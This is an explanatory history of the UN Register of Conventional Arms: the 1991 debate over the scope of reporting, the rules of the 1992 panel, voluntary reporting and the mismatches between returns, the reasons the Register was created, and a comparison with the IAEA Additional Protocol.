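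Algeria warned that a register confined to conventional weapons would have only partial results, and asked for the most destructive weapons to be added soon. Iran regretted that the sponsors had missed a chance to create the UN's first comprehensive reporting system for arms. Syria said the Register was unjust to countries that make no weapons. It also wanted the resolution to mention military agreements under which states develop, produce or store arms together. North Korea called the text biased against countries that receive arms, but hoped it would help bring about limits on transfers of nuclear weapons.

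Wulf thought regional conflicts lay behind many of these statements. In his reading, Pakistan wanted India to report its arms production, and North Korea wanted the same of South Korea. Algeria, Iran and Syria wanted the Register to include the Middle East's chemical and nuclear arsenals, especially Israel's nuclear weapons. He concluded that the dispute was as much among developing countries as between rich and poor ones.

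Pakistan's case resembles the example of Northland and Southland. India built Soviet-designed tanks and fighter aircraft under licence, while Pakistan relied more on importing finished weapons. Under the 1991 rules, the Register would include 40 tanks that Pakistan bought from abroad but not 40 made in an Indian factory.

North Korea's complaint is less convincing. South Korea was building tanks, but so was North Korea, which also sold ballistic missiles abroad. North Korea claimed to speak for countries that receive arms, but a register of transfers threatened its interests as an exporter at least as much as its interests as a recipient.

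Data on conventional production would not have satisfied the Arab states and Iran. Israel made its own tanks and missiles, but its neighbours worried most about its nuclear weapons, which it neither confirmed nor denied having. An Arab government could ask why it should disclose its tanks while Israel kept silent about far more dangerous weapons. A sponsor of the Register could answer that it would never begin if it had to wait for Israel to declare its nuclear weapons. Both points were valid, which helps explain why the argument lasted so long.

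Wulf's explanation does not fit Uganda, which was not thinking of a particular rival's factories. Uganda regretted that the resolution neglected production, stockpiles and advanced technology, but it said its main worry was that donors might use the Register when deciding who should receive development aid. That fear had some basis, because Japan, one of the resolution's sponsors, had announced in April 1991 that it would consider a country's military spending and arms trade when giving aid. Uganda's worry reflected the old suspicion between North and South, as did Cuba's attack on the United States.

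Lithuania, which had recovered its independence that year, supported the resolution but raised a practical difficulty with the annex, which asked governments to report weapons that entered or left their territory. Soviet troops were still stationed in Lithuania without its consent, and they did not tell its government what they brought in or took out. The 1992 panel of experts dealt with this by counting a weapon as transferred only if ownership and control also changed hands.

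### Was there a case for starting with transfers?

Transfers are easier to check than stocks or production because each transfer involves two governments, so outsiders can compare the importer's return with the exporter's. Only a country's own government knows for certain how many tanks its factories deliver or its depots contain. If it left 100 tanks out of a report on its holdings, no second return would reveal the omission. Without inspections, which nobody was proposing, figures on holdings would have been easier to falsify than figures on transfers.

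The argument that transfers can be checked by comparing two governments' reports is weaker in practice, because it works only if both governments report the transfer. Laurance and colleagues counted 192 transfers in the first year's returns but could confirm only 51 from both sides. For another 126, one government had not taken part or had left the transfer out.

Reporting holdings can also be riskier, because a list of everything an army has comes closer to showing how to defeat it than a list of last year's purchases. But countries' positions in the 1991 debate did not fit this risk well. Several of those that demanded figures on stockpiles had powerful enemies and closed governments, and were among the least likely to publish their own. Many of the sponsors could have supplied the figures without much trouble. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, its members were about to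 tell each other every year how many tanks, guns and combat aircraft they had and where they kept them. Chalmers and Greene, in the text that Laurance and colleagues reprint, date the first exchange to 15 December 1992. Although this information went only to treaty partners and not to the whole world, the exchange shows that secrecy about numbers was not the main obstacle for most Europeans.

Nobody in the December debate defended secrecy about holdings or production. Defenders of the limited register described it as a first step. Ian Anthony, who led SIPRI's arms trade project when the first returns came in, argued in his preface to the same book that governments were choosing between a voluntary, limited register and no register at all.

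He was probably right. Developing countries had enough votes to pass Egypt's version if they had stayed together, but a register depends on governments to send in data, and a handful of exporters had most of it. If those exporters had voted against a comprehensive register and then ignored it, it would have contained little data. The exporters could have passed a register of transfers over the objections of Egypt and Pakistan, but many importers would then have stayed out. Each side needed the other to take part, so they settled on reporting transfers at once and discussing everything else later.

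### The bargain in the text

In resolution 46/36 L, the UN General Assembly expressed this compromise largely through its choice of verbs. Paragraph 9 "calls upon" all member states to report their imports and exports every year. Paragraph 10 "invites" them to add "available background information" on their holdings, procurement through national production and relevant policies. Neither verb creates a legal duty, but a government fails to do what the Assembly asked only if it doesn't report its imports and exports.

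The word "available" weakens the invitation further, because a government that has not compiled figures on its holdings does not have to start. Wagenmakers, the chairman of the 1992 panel, pointed out that governments could send an existing defence white paper or policy statement. That made the request easy to meet, but it meant that the answers would not be comparable, since one country might list every tank while another might send a general statement of its defence policy.

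The Assembly also treated the two kinds of information differently once they reached New York.

| Subject | What governments should do | Who can read the answers | What the Assembly promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports and exports | Report every year, in seven categories | Everyone, in the UN's yearly report | A review that might add categories |
| Holdings and national production | Send background information if they wish | Other governments, on request; the yearly report has only an index | A study of "early expansion" in 1992, work at the Conference on Disarmament and a review in 1994 |
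| Advanced military technology and weapons of mass destruction | Nothing | Nobody | Work at the Conference on Disarmament |

A journalist or researcher reading the index would learn that a government had sent information about its holdings, but not what that information was. Publicity was supposed to restrain governments, but it would apply in full only to transfers.

In return, the countries that wanted more received several promises. Paragraph 8 instructed the 1992 panel to report on ways to achieve an "early expansion" of the Register by adding weapons categories and including holdings and national production. Paragraph 10 described the invitation as an interim arrangement, "pending the expansion of the Register", which suggested that expansion was only a matter of time. Under paragraph 11, governments would send in their views by 30 April 1994, and a new group of experts would then prepare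 a report so that the Assembly could decide that autumn.

Under paragraph 12, the Conference on Disarmament was to address the whole question of excessive and destabilizing accumulations of arms, including holdings and national production, and devise "practical means" of making them more open. Paragraph 13 added weapons of mass destruction and the transfer of advanced technology with military uses.

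The text supports Cuba's complaint that the promise to expand the Register was ambiguous. The Assembly set dates for studies, views and reports, but not for expansion, and it did not specify what would happen if the experts disagreed. It could have decided, for example, that governments would report holdings from 1995 unless it voted otherwise. Instead, a failure to agree would leave the 1991 arrangement in place.

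The procedure also made expansion difficult. The 1994 group had to take account of the Conference's work, and both the Conference and UN expert groups normally work by consensus. Governments that wanted expansion therefore needed every participant's agreement at each stage, and a single opponent could block it at any of them.

The sponsors may still have made the promise in good faith. Wagenmakers wrote in 1993 that the 150 countries that had voted for the resolution would want holdings and production included early. He thought this was especially important to states in or near regional conflicts. He also worried that some governments would treat the Register as the maximum they should disclose rather than the minimum. Chalmers and Greene warned at about the same time that an approach that was too gradual could lose political momentum.

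Laurance thought the promise also tested the critics' sincerity. If they wanted a wider register, he argued, they had a strong reason to report in the first two years and see whether the sponsors would keep their word. Staying away would strengthen those who had dismissed the exercise as rhetoric.

### What became of the promise

There were some encouraging signs at first. According to the UN General Assembly, more than 40 governments sponsored a follow-up draft resolution there in the autumn of 1992. The sponsors now included the United States, as well as Argentina and Brazil, which had opposed the original version a year earlier. Of the 78 governments that responded to the first request for returns, 34 included some background information.

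The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee on transparency in armaments, which met in 1993 and 1994. The committee did not agree on a method for reporting holdings or production, or on a definition of an excessive accumulation, and the Conference did not revive it in 1995. During these years, Germany and Argentina suggested a separate register for nuclear weapons. That might have freed the conventional Register from the dispute over Israel, but the nuclear powers did not take up the proposal.

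The 1994 group of experts thus had no help from Geneva, and it could not agree to expand the Register either, so states were still only invited to provide data on stocks and production. The Assembly arranged another review for 1997, and *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997) describes how that review failed too.

Experts from 25 countries held three meetings in New York in 1997 and an informal workshop in Tokyo. Early on, they seemed close to agreeing on modest changes to the existing categories. These would have lowered the threshold for artillery from 100 millimetres to 75, for warships from the 750 tonnes set by the 1992 panel to 400, and for missiles from a range of 25 kilometres to 10. Most experts also wanted to add ground-to-air missiles.

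Egypt refused to accept the package unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction. South Africa and some others then said they would agree only if it also covered light weapons, such as rifles. Most governments rejected the demand to include nuclear weapons, some because they opposed any nuclear register and others because they feared the issue would paralyse this one. Several also doubted that they could count rifles reliably. The group dropped even the changes that nearly everyone had been willing to accept.

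It did not agree on holdings and production either, and left them for yet another review. But it did recommend that the UN publish whatever background information governments sent in alongside the figures on transfers. This corrected the odd arrangement under which the public saw only an index. It also gave governments that volunteered their figures more credit, without putting new pressure on the rest.

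By then the results of Laurance's test were mixed. India had reported every year, and so had Pakistan, despite its reservations. Iran was reporting regularly. Egypt had reported for the first year and then stopped, and the other Arab states also stayed out, objecting that the Register did not cover nuclear warheads. North Korea did not report. Chalmers and Greene found it frustrating that Egypt had blocked improvements to a system it no longer took part in. Some experts had given way in the hope of bringing Egypt back, but Chalmers and Greene doubted that it would return.

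The Arab boycott also confirmed that an importer cannot keep its purchases out of a register of transfers by refusing to report them when its suppliers do. The Middle East and North Africa were receiving about 40 per cent of the world's deliveries of major weapons. In 1997 alone, suppliers reported sending the region 484 tanks, 1,463 armoured combat vehicles and 28 combat aircraft.

Figures on stocks and production came mostly from countries that had little to fear from giving them. In the Register's fifth year, 23 of the 29 members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, gave details of their holdings, their national procurement or both. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico also reported their holdings. Armenia and Azerbaijan did too, although they had recently fought a war with each other, which suggests that even bitter rivals will sometimes publish such figures. States in the Middle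 East and on the Korean peninsula generally did not follow their example.

Later reviews slightly widened the range of weapons covered, and in 2003 governments lowered the artillery threshold to 75 millimetres and added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Data on holdings and national production was still voluntary background information in 2025. By 2026, more than thirty years after the Assembly had promised an early expansion, no review had given stocks and production the same status as transfers.

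## Why is reporting voluntary, and how do the rules work?

States report arms imports and exports voluntarily, as they do stocks and production, but the General Assembly asked for the import and export data more firmly. The experts who proposed the register in 1991 had suggested starting this way.

### Three kinds of commitment

The United Nations experts wrote in their study that participation in a reporting system could be voluntary, politically binding or legally binding. In a voluntary system, governments follow common rules but can withdraw whenever they like. A politically binding commitment is a public promise between governments, such as the Stockholm Document of 1986. Breaking such a promise damages a government's reputation but does not violate international law. A legally binding commitment would usually require a treaty.

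The experts wrote that the register could "initially" be voluntary, like the UN's system for reporting military spending, and it is still voluntary more than thirty years later. A voluntary register would require no negotiated agreement, and the UN could start it before every country was ready to take part. Running it would also reveal problems that might not be evident beforehand. Starting this way was sensible because no organisation had ever collected official counts of the weapons traded worldwide.

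The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/36 L and its annex without the word "voluntary", which Egypt's amendments would have inserted. The omission made no legal difference, but it probably helped the Register a little politically. If a government did not report, a diplomat could remind it that the Assembly had called on every member to do so, and the government could not answer that the resolution itself described reporting as optional.

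Diplomats who worked on the Register described it differently. Wagenmakers, who chaired the 1992 panel, wrote that states supplied information voluntarily. In the English text of the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 28th Meeting* (1992), Mexico's delegate, González, told the First Committee in November 1992 that member states "must provide" information on their exports, together with data on their holdings and national production. The UN had requested data on exports and only invited data on holdings, so "must provide" was too strong for both, especially for holdings.

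### Would a binding register have worked better?

Ian Anthony thought the only alternative to a voluntary register was no register, and the practical obstacles to a binding one support his view. Laurance and colleagues note that several countries' laws did not allow governments to publish data on arms transfers, and that some sales contracts had confidentiality clauses. Russia planned to ask all its customers for permission before it disclosed their purchases. Ukraine, newly independent, had almost no export controls, and Laurance thought it could not have complied. A treaty would have put governments like these in breach as soon as it took effect, so they would have had good reason not to sign it.

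Anthony did not consider a politically binding register, which would have needed no ratification. European governments had shown with the Stockholm Document that such agreements could work, but 35 countries had needed more than two and a half years to negotiate it. A worldwide agreement would have had to satisfy more than 160 governments, some of them enemies. It might have been possible eventually, but it was very unlikely by January 1992.

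The objection to voluntary reporting is that it let the states of most concern stay out. Those that did not report in the first year included Iraq, Iran, Syria, Saudi Arabia and North Korea, which SIPRI ranked as the ninth-largest exporter of major weapons in 1992. Chalmers and Greene warned in 1993 that some states might be tempted to "free ride" by reading other governments' reports while withholding their own.

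A treaty would probably not have made states such as Egypt, Iraq, North Korea and Syria report, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. All four declined to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in January 1993. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 later made yearly reports on arms transfers a legal duty for its members. Russia did not join and the United States did not ratify it, and by the early 2020s roughly a third of the members were not submitting the required reports.

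Voluntary reporting therefore probably kept few governments out of the Register. It did more harm to the quality of the reports, because a participating government can skip a year or leave out a sale, and nobody has the authority to demand a correction.

Supporters hoped that states would report to avoid embarrassment, even without a legal duty. Laurance argued that a state hesitant to report a deal would have more reason to if its trading partner was likely to disclose it anyway. Saudi Arabia still did not take part, although Laurance and colleagues could list 483 armoured combat vehicles, 175 artillery pieces, 11 combat aircraft and more than 50,000 rockets and missiles from its suppliers' returns for 1992.

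### The 1992 panel

The Assembly left the working rules to a panel of experts from 17 countries, which met for a total of five weeks over three sessions in the first half of 1992. Unlike the group behind the 1991 study, the panel included experts from France and China. Herbert Wulf, a consultant to the panel, recalls that its members were still making compromises on the last day.

The panel's members first disagreed about how much they were allowed to change. The Chinese and Egyptian members, supported by most members from developing countries, wanted to redefine the seven categories of weapons and add to them. The French, British and American members wanted to stay as close as possible to the General Assembly's text. The panel adjusted the definitions, added no categories and left larger changes to the 1994 review.

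González told the First Committee that Mexico's expert had joined the consensus but that Mexico was disappointed. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that experts from some arms-producing countries had blocked more detailed reporting on grounds of national security. The UN General Assembly still adopted a follow-up resolution without a vote on 9 December 1992, exactly a year after creating the Register. Cuba and Iraq, which had abstained in 1991, did not insist on a vote.

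### What counts as a transfer, and when

The 1991 experts listed several points when a government could report a sale: when it signs the contract, when deliveries begin or end, or when the buyer can use the weapons. The Register records deliveries made in the previous calendar year. Laurance and colleagues explain that governments had repeatedly failed to agree in advance on which sales would be destabilizing, and that an accumulation can be judged only in context and after the fact. Deliveries are also more certain than orders, which buyers sometimes reduce or cancel.

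As a result, the Register gives little idea of future deliveries. Excluding weapons made under licence, SIPRI knew of 143 deals in the Register's categories with deliveries in 1992. The returns did not cover another 197 deals that SIPRI listed as on order but for which it had recorded no deliveries that year.

Even the date of a delivery can be uncertain. The panel could not agree on how to define it, so it told governments to apply their own criteria and invited them to explain these in their returns. Germany reported exporting a submarine to South Korea in 1992 because the two sides had signed the necessary documents that year. South Korea did not report it because the shipyard still had the submarine, under a German flag, at the end of the year. Presumably South Korea would report it for 1993 and Germany would not, so the submarine could appear in two successive years without the two countries'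 returns matching in either.

Under the panel's rule, arms count as transferred only if title and control pass to the other state. This settled Lithuania's difficulty with Soviet troops, and it means that states don't report arms sent abroad for the sender's own forces. Before the Gulf War, the United States shipped well over a thousand tanks to Saudi Arabia for American forces. Without the rule, Saudi Arabia would have had to report such a shipment as imports. The rule also excludes tanks that an army stores in an ally's depots.

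Under this rule, a transfer can also take place without a weapon crossing a border. If the United States had given some of its tanks to the Saudi army when American troops went home, it would have had an export to report and Saudi Arabia an import, although the tanks would not have moved.

The rules were harder to apply to the breakup of the Soviet Union, because several new states acquired title to Soviet weapons already on their soil, which could have made them importers. Russia left its transfers to Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia and Moldova out of its report to the Register, explaining that they were part of an agreed division of the Soviet forces.

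### Counting weapons

The 1991 experts considered asking for the financial terms of each deal, but states report only the number of weapons to the Register. The League's yearbook had relied on monetary values, which was a weakness. Prices are also commercial secrets, and they are a poor measure of gifts or surplus stock sold cheaply. In 1992 Greece and Turkey received 1,180 of the 1,733 tanks in the Register, mostly older ones that the United States and Germany had to remove from central Europe under the 1990 treaty. Reporting by price might have made this transfer, one of the largest movements of tanks in years, look trivial.

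The Register does not record prices, so it cannot show how much money the arms trade takes from development. Laurance and colleagues accept that the number of weapons is enough to judge their effect on a conflict, but not their effect on an economy.

The drafters saved work by borrowing from the 1990 treaty, in which European and North American governments had just defined most of the categories. A protocol to that treaty listed the existing models in each category. The Register has no such list, so each government decides for itself whether an armed training aircraft is a combat aircraft. Switzerland delivered PC-9 trainers to Thailand in 1992 but submitted a report declaring no transfers. Air forces in several countries, including Iraq, had used Swiss trainers of this family as armed aircraft.

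The panel's changes to the categories were mostly small. It lowered the minimum gun calibre for armoured combat vehicles from 20 to 12.5 millimetres and made clear that long-range unguided rockets counted as missiles. At the Malaysian member's suggestion, it reduced the threshold for warships from 850 to 750 tonnes, which added some corvettes to the category.

A more important change was the inclusion of small, fast missile boats, which usually displace about 250 tonnes and sell in larger numbers than big warships. The panel's British member, supported by the American, saw no need to include them because governments would have to report the missiles anyway. Most members disagreed, and the final rules cover smaller vessels if they can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres.

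The Chinese expert, who had proposed leaving out ground-to-air missiles, also wanted to include tanker and early-warning aircraft because they help an air force to attack. The panel accepted only combat aircraft adapted for tasks such as reconnaissance and electronic warfare. The outcome is not very consistent, since the rules cover an old fighter with a short range but not a tanker that lets bombers reach a distant city.

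### The remarks column and the number 606

The return has one page for exports and another for imports. Besides the details the Assembly had requested, it has a column for any place where the goods stopped on the way. Two more columns on the right are for a description of the weapon and comments on the transfer.

The form's last columns caused the sharpest disagreement on the panel. If a government leaves them blank and enters only "12 combat aircraft", a reader cannot tell whether these are modern fighters or light aircraft with machine guns. The Brazilian and Italian members argued that treating the two alike was the opposite of transparency. Several members from industrialised countries answered that the form had to be simple if every country was to use it, and that details could harm national security. Many developing countries that had been wary of the Register now wanted detailed returns,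 while some of the countries that had promoted it wanted less detail.

The Brazilian, Canadian and Italian members suggested a compromise in which the form would include the columns, set apart from the others by a small gap, and governments could leave them blank. One member called this information "very voluntary". Laurance noted that even an optional column made some governments uneasy, because a state that had once named its weapons would find it awkward to stop.

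In the first year, 31 governments used these columns. Laurance and colleagues credit only Germany, among the largest exporters, with using them to identify what it had sold. Britain reported importing 6,888 items from Germany in the missile category, and Germany identified them all in its return as M-26 artillery rockets. In its own remarks, Britain described several of its transfers as "Obsolete equipment for museums".

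Descriptions matter most in the missile category, because governments report missiles and launchers there as a single total. Under the panel's rules, a country that imports six launchers, 100 missiles to fire from them, and 500 missiles for its ships and aircraft enters 606. A country that imports 600 launchers and six missiles enters the same number. Without a description, readers can't tell how many of each a country imported.

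Wulf writes that the panel knew counting missiles and their launchers together was like "adding apples and pears", but that the British and American members in particular refused to separate the figures. They may have worried that a separate count of missiles would show how long a force could keep firing. An Australian government paper for a January 1993 workshop on the Register listed war stocks of missiles among the things most defence ministries would not disclose.

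The rule made some of the first returns hard to interpret. The United States reported sending 1,212 items in this category to Bahrain and 1,164 to Turkey. Laurance and colleagues were confident that most of Bahrain's were artillery rockets, since Bahrain needed only a few long-range guided missiles, but they could not say the same about Turkey's.

### Comparing the returns

The UN's staff file and circulate the returns without checking them. The 1991 experts had thought a commission might one day settle discrepancies. While governments were setting up the Register, someone proposed a body to reconcile the returns before publication. Anthony writes that the governments rejected the idea because comparing exporters' returns with importers' was supposed to provide the check. If a committee made the figures agree beforehand, readers would not learn that governments had reported different ones.

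An exporter's report of a transfer should match the importer's. For example, Britain reported exporting four artillery pieces to Brazil, Brazil reported importing four, and SIPRI had independently recorded four. Perfect matches like this were rare.

The Secretary-General had invited 186 governments to report. By 25 September 1993, almost five months after the deadline, 78 had replied, about half the number that had voted for the Register. Twenty-four reported exports and 37 reported imports. Many of the others, including Cuba, sent nil returns.

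The exporters that replied accounted for about 98 per cent of exports by SIPRI's valuation, but the importers that replied accounted for only about 65 per cent of imports. Of the 19 exporters on SIPRI's list, only North Korea and South Africa gave no information on their exports. South Africa replied that it could not report any because it was under a UN embargo.

These percentages measure how much of the trade the countries that replied account for, not how much of it they disclosed. A large exporter would count fully towards the 98 per cent even if it left out half its sales.

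Laurance and colleagues compared the exporters' returns with the importers'. They took 159 entries from the exporters' forms and added 33 that appeared only on importers' forms, for a total of 192. They were fairly lenient, counting two figures as a match if they differed by no more than 15 per cent. For example, France's report of 26 artillery pieces exported to Singapore matched Singapore's report of 24.

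| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Both governments reported similar numbers | 51 |
| Both reported the transfer, but with different numbers | 17 |
| The other government sent a return but left the transfer out | 73 |
| The other government sent no return | 51 |
| Total | 192 |

This breakdown has 124 entries that could not be checked. Laurance and colleagues give 126 in their summary, which would bring the total to 194, so one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, the check confirmed only about a quarter of the entries.

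Voluntary reporting explains the 51 entries for which the other government sent no return. Almost half of these involved the Middle East and North Africa. For another 73, both governments chose to report, but one left the transfer out. Vague definitions probably caused many of these gaps. Germany listed 6,462 rockets for Britain, France and Italy that none of the three reported, possibly because they helped to produce the rocket system and did not think of the rockets as imports. Warships had the worst record, with 25 of the 33 in the Register missing from one side's return.

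SIPRI's study gives a much better result for tanks, with 90 per cent verified. But it counts a tank as verified if both governments reported the deal, even when their numbers were far apart. For example, the United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece, but Greece reported receiving 347. If only matching figures count, the share falls to 19 per cent.

A single large deal can also distort the totals. Brazil reported selling 50,328 artillery rockets to Saudi Arabia, about two-thirds of all the items in the Register, but Saudi Arabia did not submit a report. Largely for this reason, exporter and importer reports matched for only 12 per cent of all items. If Saudi Arabia had reported the rockets, the share would have risen to about 80 per cent, even though the Register would have contained little more information about tanks, ships or aircraft.

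Laurance and colleagues found no evidence that any government had cheated, and could explain every discrepancy in some other way. This is not strong evidence of honesty, because they relied on public sources and would have missed a well-hidden sale. But several governments did volunteer sales that outsiders had missed. Bulgaria disclosed 210 artillery pieces for Syria, and France disclosed the 175 for Saudi Arabia, although neither buyer sent a return that could have exposed an omission.

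Comparing returns cannot reveal a transfer that both governments leave out. Brazil and Colombia both reported for 1992, but neither mentioned the Tucano training aircraft that Brazil had delivered. SIPRI knew about them from public sources. Laurance and colleagues also worried that governments might start agreeing on figures before sending them in. More entries would then match, but they would no longer confirm each other independently.

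## Did the Gulf War cause the Register?

By the time the first returns reached New York in 1993, most people who had worked on the Register thought the war had brought it about. Laurance and colleagues wrote that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had created a consensus about the dangers of arms transfers, which led to the Register. Ten years later, Wezeman argued that without such a shock, Western governments might never have cared enough about the subject for a global measure to succeed. But Chalmers and Greene named two conditions, the war and the end of the Cold War. Other factors may also have contributed, including the preparatory work under way since 1988 and the desire of exporters and importers to avoid stricter controls.

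Nobody can directly test whether the Register would have been founded without the war. But each explanation implies that certain governments changed their minds at certain times, and some of these implications can be checked against the record.

### Four explanations and the record

If the war was decisive, governments that had resisted disclosing arms sales should have changed their position after August 1990 and given Iraq as the reason. Britain did both. In October 1990 it was still keeping its own arms sales to Iraq secret, but in April 1991 it proposed a worldwide register. The G7 leaders also cited Iraq when they backed the idea in July. But John Major had replaced Margaret Thatcher as prime minister in November 1990, which may explain part of Britain's change.

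Other facts fit the Gulf War explanation less well. Iraq's neighbours had the most reason to fear it, yet no Arab government sponsored the resolution, and neither Kuwait nor Saudi Arabia was reporting regularly six years later. The Assembly had also decided in 1988 to take up the subject in the autumn of 1991, so it would have received a report on publicising the arms trade even if Iraq had never invaded Kuwait.

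If the end of the Cold War led to the Register, we would expect earlier progress, led by Washington and Moscow, and there was some. The Soviet Union, which had voted to stop the debate in 1976, sponsored the resolution in 1991. The United Nations experts noted that in May 1990, three months before the invasion, the UN Disarmament Commission had reported that restraint and greater openness in arms transfers could help promote peace. Every member state has a seat on the commission. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, SIPRI's director, wrote in his foreword to the book by Laurance and colleagues that the end of the Cold War had allowed governments to release substantive information.

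The United States, however, was one of the last governments to sponsor the Register. Much of the earlier opposition also had little to do with East-West rivalry. Herbert Wulf blames the failure of the 1968 draft mainly on non-aligned countries, and better relations between the superpowers gave those countries no obvious reason to publish their arms purchases. Better relations help explain why a register had become possible by about 1990, but not why the General Assembly created one in December 1991.

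The effects of the Cold War thaw are also hard to separate from those of the war. The Security Council could act against Iraq because Moscow did not use its veto. Without the thaw, states would not have formed a common front in 1991, and they might not have drawn the same lesson from the war.

If the preparatory work mattered most instead, the Assembly should have adopted roughly what the experts recommended, on the timetable it had set in 1988, while ideas without similar preparation failed. This is more or less what happened. At least one government had also changed its mind before the war. Ernie Regehr, who worked for the peace organisation Project Ploughshares and was the Canadian member of the experts' group, recalled in an interview for *The Importance of Being Ernie* (Bourret 1992) that Canada's government had at first seen no evidence that transparency would lead to restraint. It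 later co-sponsored the resolution that set up the experts' group, and gradually became a strong advocate. Regehr gave the peace movement some of the credit, though he was a member of it himself.

Yet preparation had not been enough before. Proposals to publicise the arms trade had been failing at the UN since 1965. Even with the experts' report finished and a resolution before the Assembly, Regehr was unsure of the outcome. Some states wanted more studies, and he suspected they were stalling.

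Finally, governments kept supporting the Register after the threat of stricter controls had passed. Their support should have weakened if, as Edward Laurance argued, they had backed it to avoid such controls. The talks among the five big exporters collapsed in late 1992, and no plan for worldwide limits came close to adoption in the next few years. Yet according to Chalmers and Greene, 82 governments had sent returns by mid-November 1993, and the number rose every year, to 92 in 1996. Fear of limits may have helped the Register to begin, but it can hardly explain why governments kept reporting. Regehr offered a simpler reason for the exporters' support: once Britain and Japan had endorsed a register, the Security Council and the G7 could hardly repudiate it.

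### The experts before and after the war

The experts' apparent change of view seems to be the best evidence that the war had an effect. Eugenio Plaja, their first chairman, was cautious about a general register in 1990. The group met twice before Iraq invaded Kuwait and twice afterwards, and by July 1991 it had unanimously recommended such a register.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Plaja was giving his own opinion, and his colleagues may have been more hopeful. The group's membership also changed, and its new chairman worked for the British government, which had proposed a register by the time the group finished. Government-appointed experts tend to follow their governments' positions, so the result may reflect new instructions more than a change in the experts' own views. The group's unanimity is also less significant than it seems, because UN expert groups normally work by consensus.

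Even if the change was real, a lot happened between the second session and the last. Germany united in October 1990, and in November 22 states signed the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Warsaw Pact formally dissolved on 1 July 1991, four days before the experts approved their report. In their conclusions, the experts gave three reasons why the time was right, without ranking them: the Persian Gulf, better East-West relations and the settlement of some regional conflicts.

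A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each of these events contributed, because they all happened between the same two dates. Measuring that would require a similar group that went through the same thaw without a war, or through a similar war without a thaw.

### A policy window

The four explanations can be combined. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, argued in a 1984 study of the US federal government that policymakers rarely start with a problem and then work out a solution. In his account, problems, proposals and politics each develop at their own pace, and major change becomes possible when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, which he called a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that the proposal often has to come first because a workable solution takes much longer to develop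 than attention to a problem lasts.

The problem became urgent on 2 August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold people's attention unless it confirms a worry they already have, and the Iran-Iraq War had given them one.

The proposal originated in the resolution of 7 December 1988, and the experts finished it on 5 July 1991. Governments and officials then revised it until enough of them could accept it, a process Kingdon called softening. By the summer of 1992 they had a register with no prices, inspections or legal duty to report.

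The experts' work had begun partly in response to a different problem. Regehr traced the interest of countries such as Colombia to illicit weapons linked to the drug trade, whereas Iraq had bought most of its weapons legally. This fits Kingdon's finding that people often develop a solution for one problem and later attach it to another.

The politics are harder to date. Relations between Moscow and Washington had been improving since the mid-1980s. The British and Japanese proposals came in April and May 1991, and the five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed the idea in July. The two prime ministers, Major and Toshiki Kaifu, come closest to what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define these in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. The Assembly voted on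 9 December 1991, sixteen months after the invasion.

Cairney and Zahariadis point out that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. Supporters of limits on arms sales had the same window in 1991, and some powerful allies in Congress, but they failed. Nobody had spent years preparing their plan, as others had for the Register. Limits would also have cost exporters money at a bad time, so the plan might have failed even with better preparation. Laurance and colleagues note that arms manufacturers were losing orders at home as the Cold War ended, and were pressing their governments not to restrict sales abroad.

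Kingdon's theory fits the Register, but anyone who looks back at a successful measure can find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics. DeLeo and colleagues report the common criticism that researchers don't define or measure the theory's terms consistently. For the Register, the dated documents show that a proposal was being prepared before the problem became urgent. The evidence that the politics were favourable is weaker, because much of it is just the fact that the resolution passed.

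### The same war and nuclear inspections

The war also drew attention to Iraq's nuclear programme, to which governments responded much more forcefully. Iraq had built secret nuclear installations at the Tuwaitha research centre, almost next door to a reactor that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting, according to *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004). Prewar estimates suggested that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb. After the war, David Kay, an IAEA official, told US senators that Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months away.

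Under Iraq's agreement with the agency, inspectors essentially checked that Iraq was not diverting the nuclear material it had declared. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but had almost never done so. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes the failure mainly to the inspection system itself and less to how the agency had applied it.

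The IAEA's board first made more use of the powers the agency already had. It confirmed that inspectors could carry out special inspections and take swabs at declared sites to look for traces of undeclared work. It also asked governments for earlier information on the design of new plants. According to the IAEA, other measures needed new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide it.

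A state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also declare factories that make parts for uranium enrichment plants, even if those factories contain no nuclear material. Inspectors can check whether the declaration is complete as well as correct. Under some conditions, they can also take samples at places the state has not declared.

Joining the protocol is voluntary, as it is with the Register, but a state that brings it into force takes on legal duties. By December 2021, 152 states had signed a protocol and 138 had brought one into force, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

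The biggest reason for the difference is probably that Iraq had broken a binding promise on nuclear weapons but not on conventional arms. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, whereas no treaty limited the size of its army. Wezeman similarly writes that conventional arms lack the clear moral and legal basis for restraint that exists for weapons of mass destruction. If a state breaks a treaty, others can start working on how to detect the next violation, but if it has made a long series of legal purchases, they first have to agree on what was wrong with them.

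Better information was also more suited to the problem of Iraq's nuclear programme than to that of its conventional arms. Inspectors had not known about the secret nuclear programme, while Iraq's main imports of tanks and aircraft were public knowledge.

The IAEA's existing inspectors and governing board also helped. The agency's staff wrote a fairly complete draft of the protocol before the formal negotiation began, and *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, another Brookhaven paper, attributes the negotiation's speed to that early draft.

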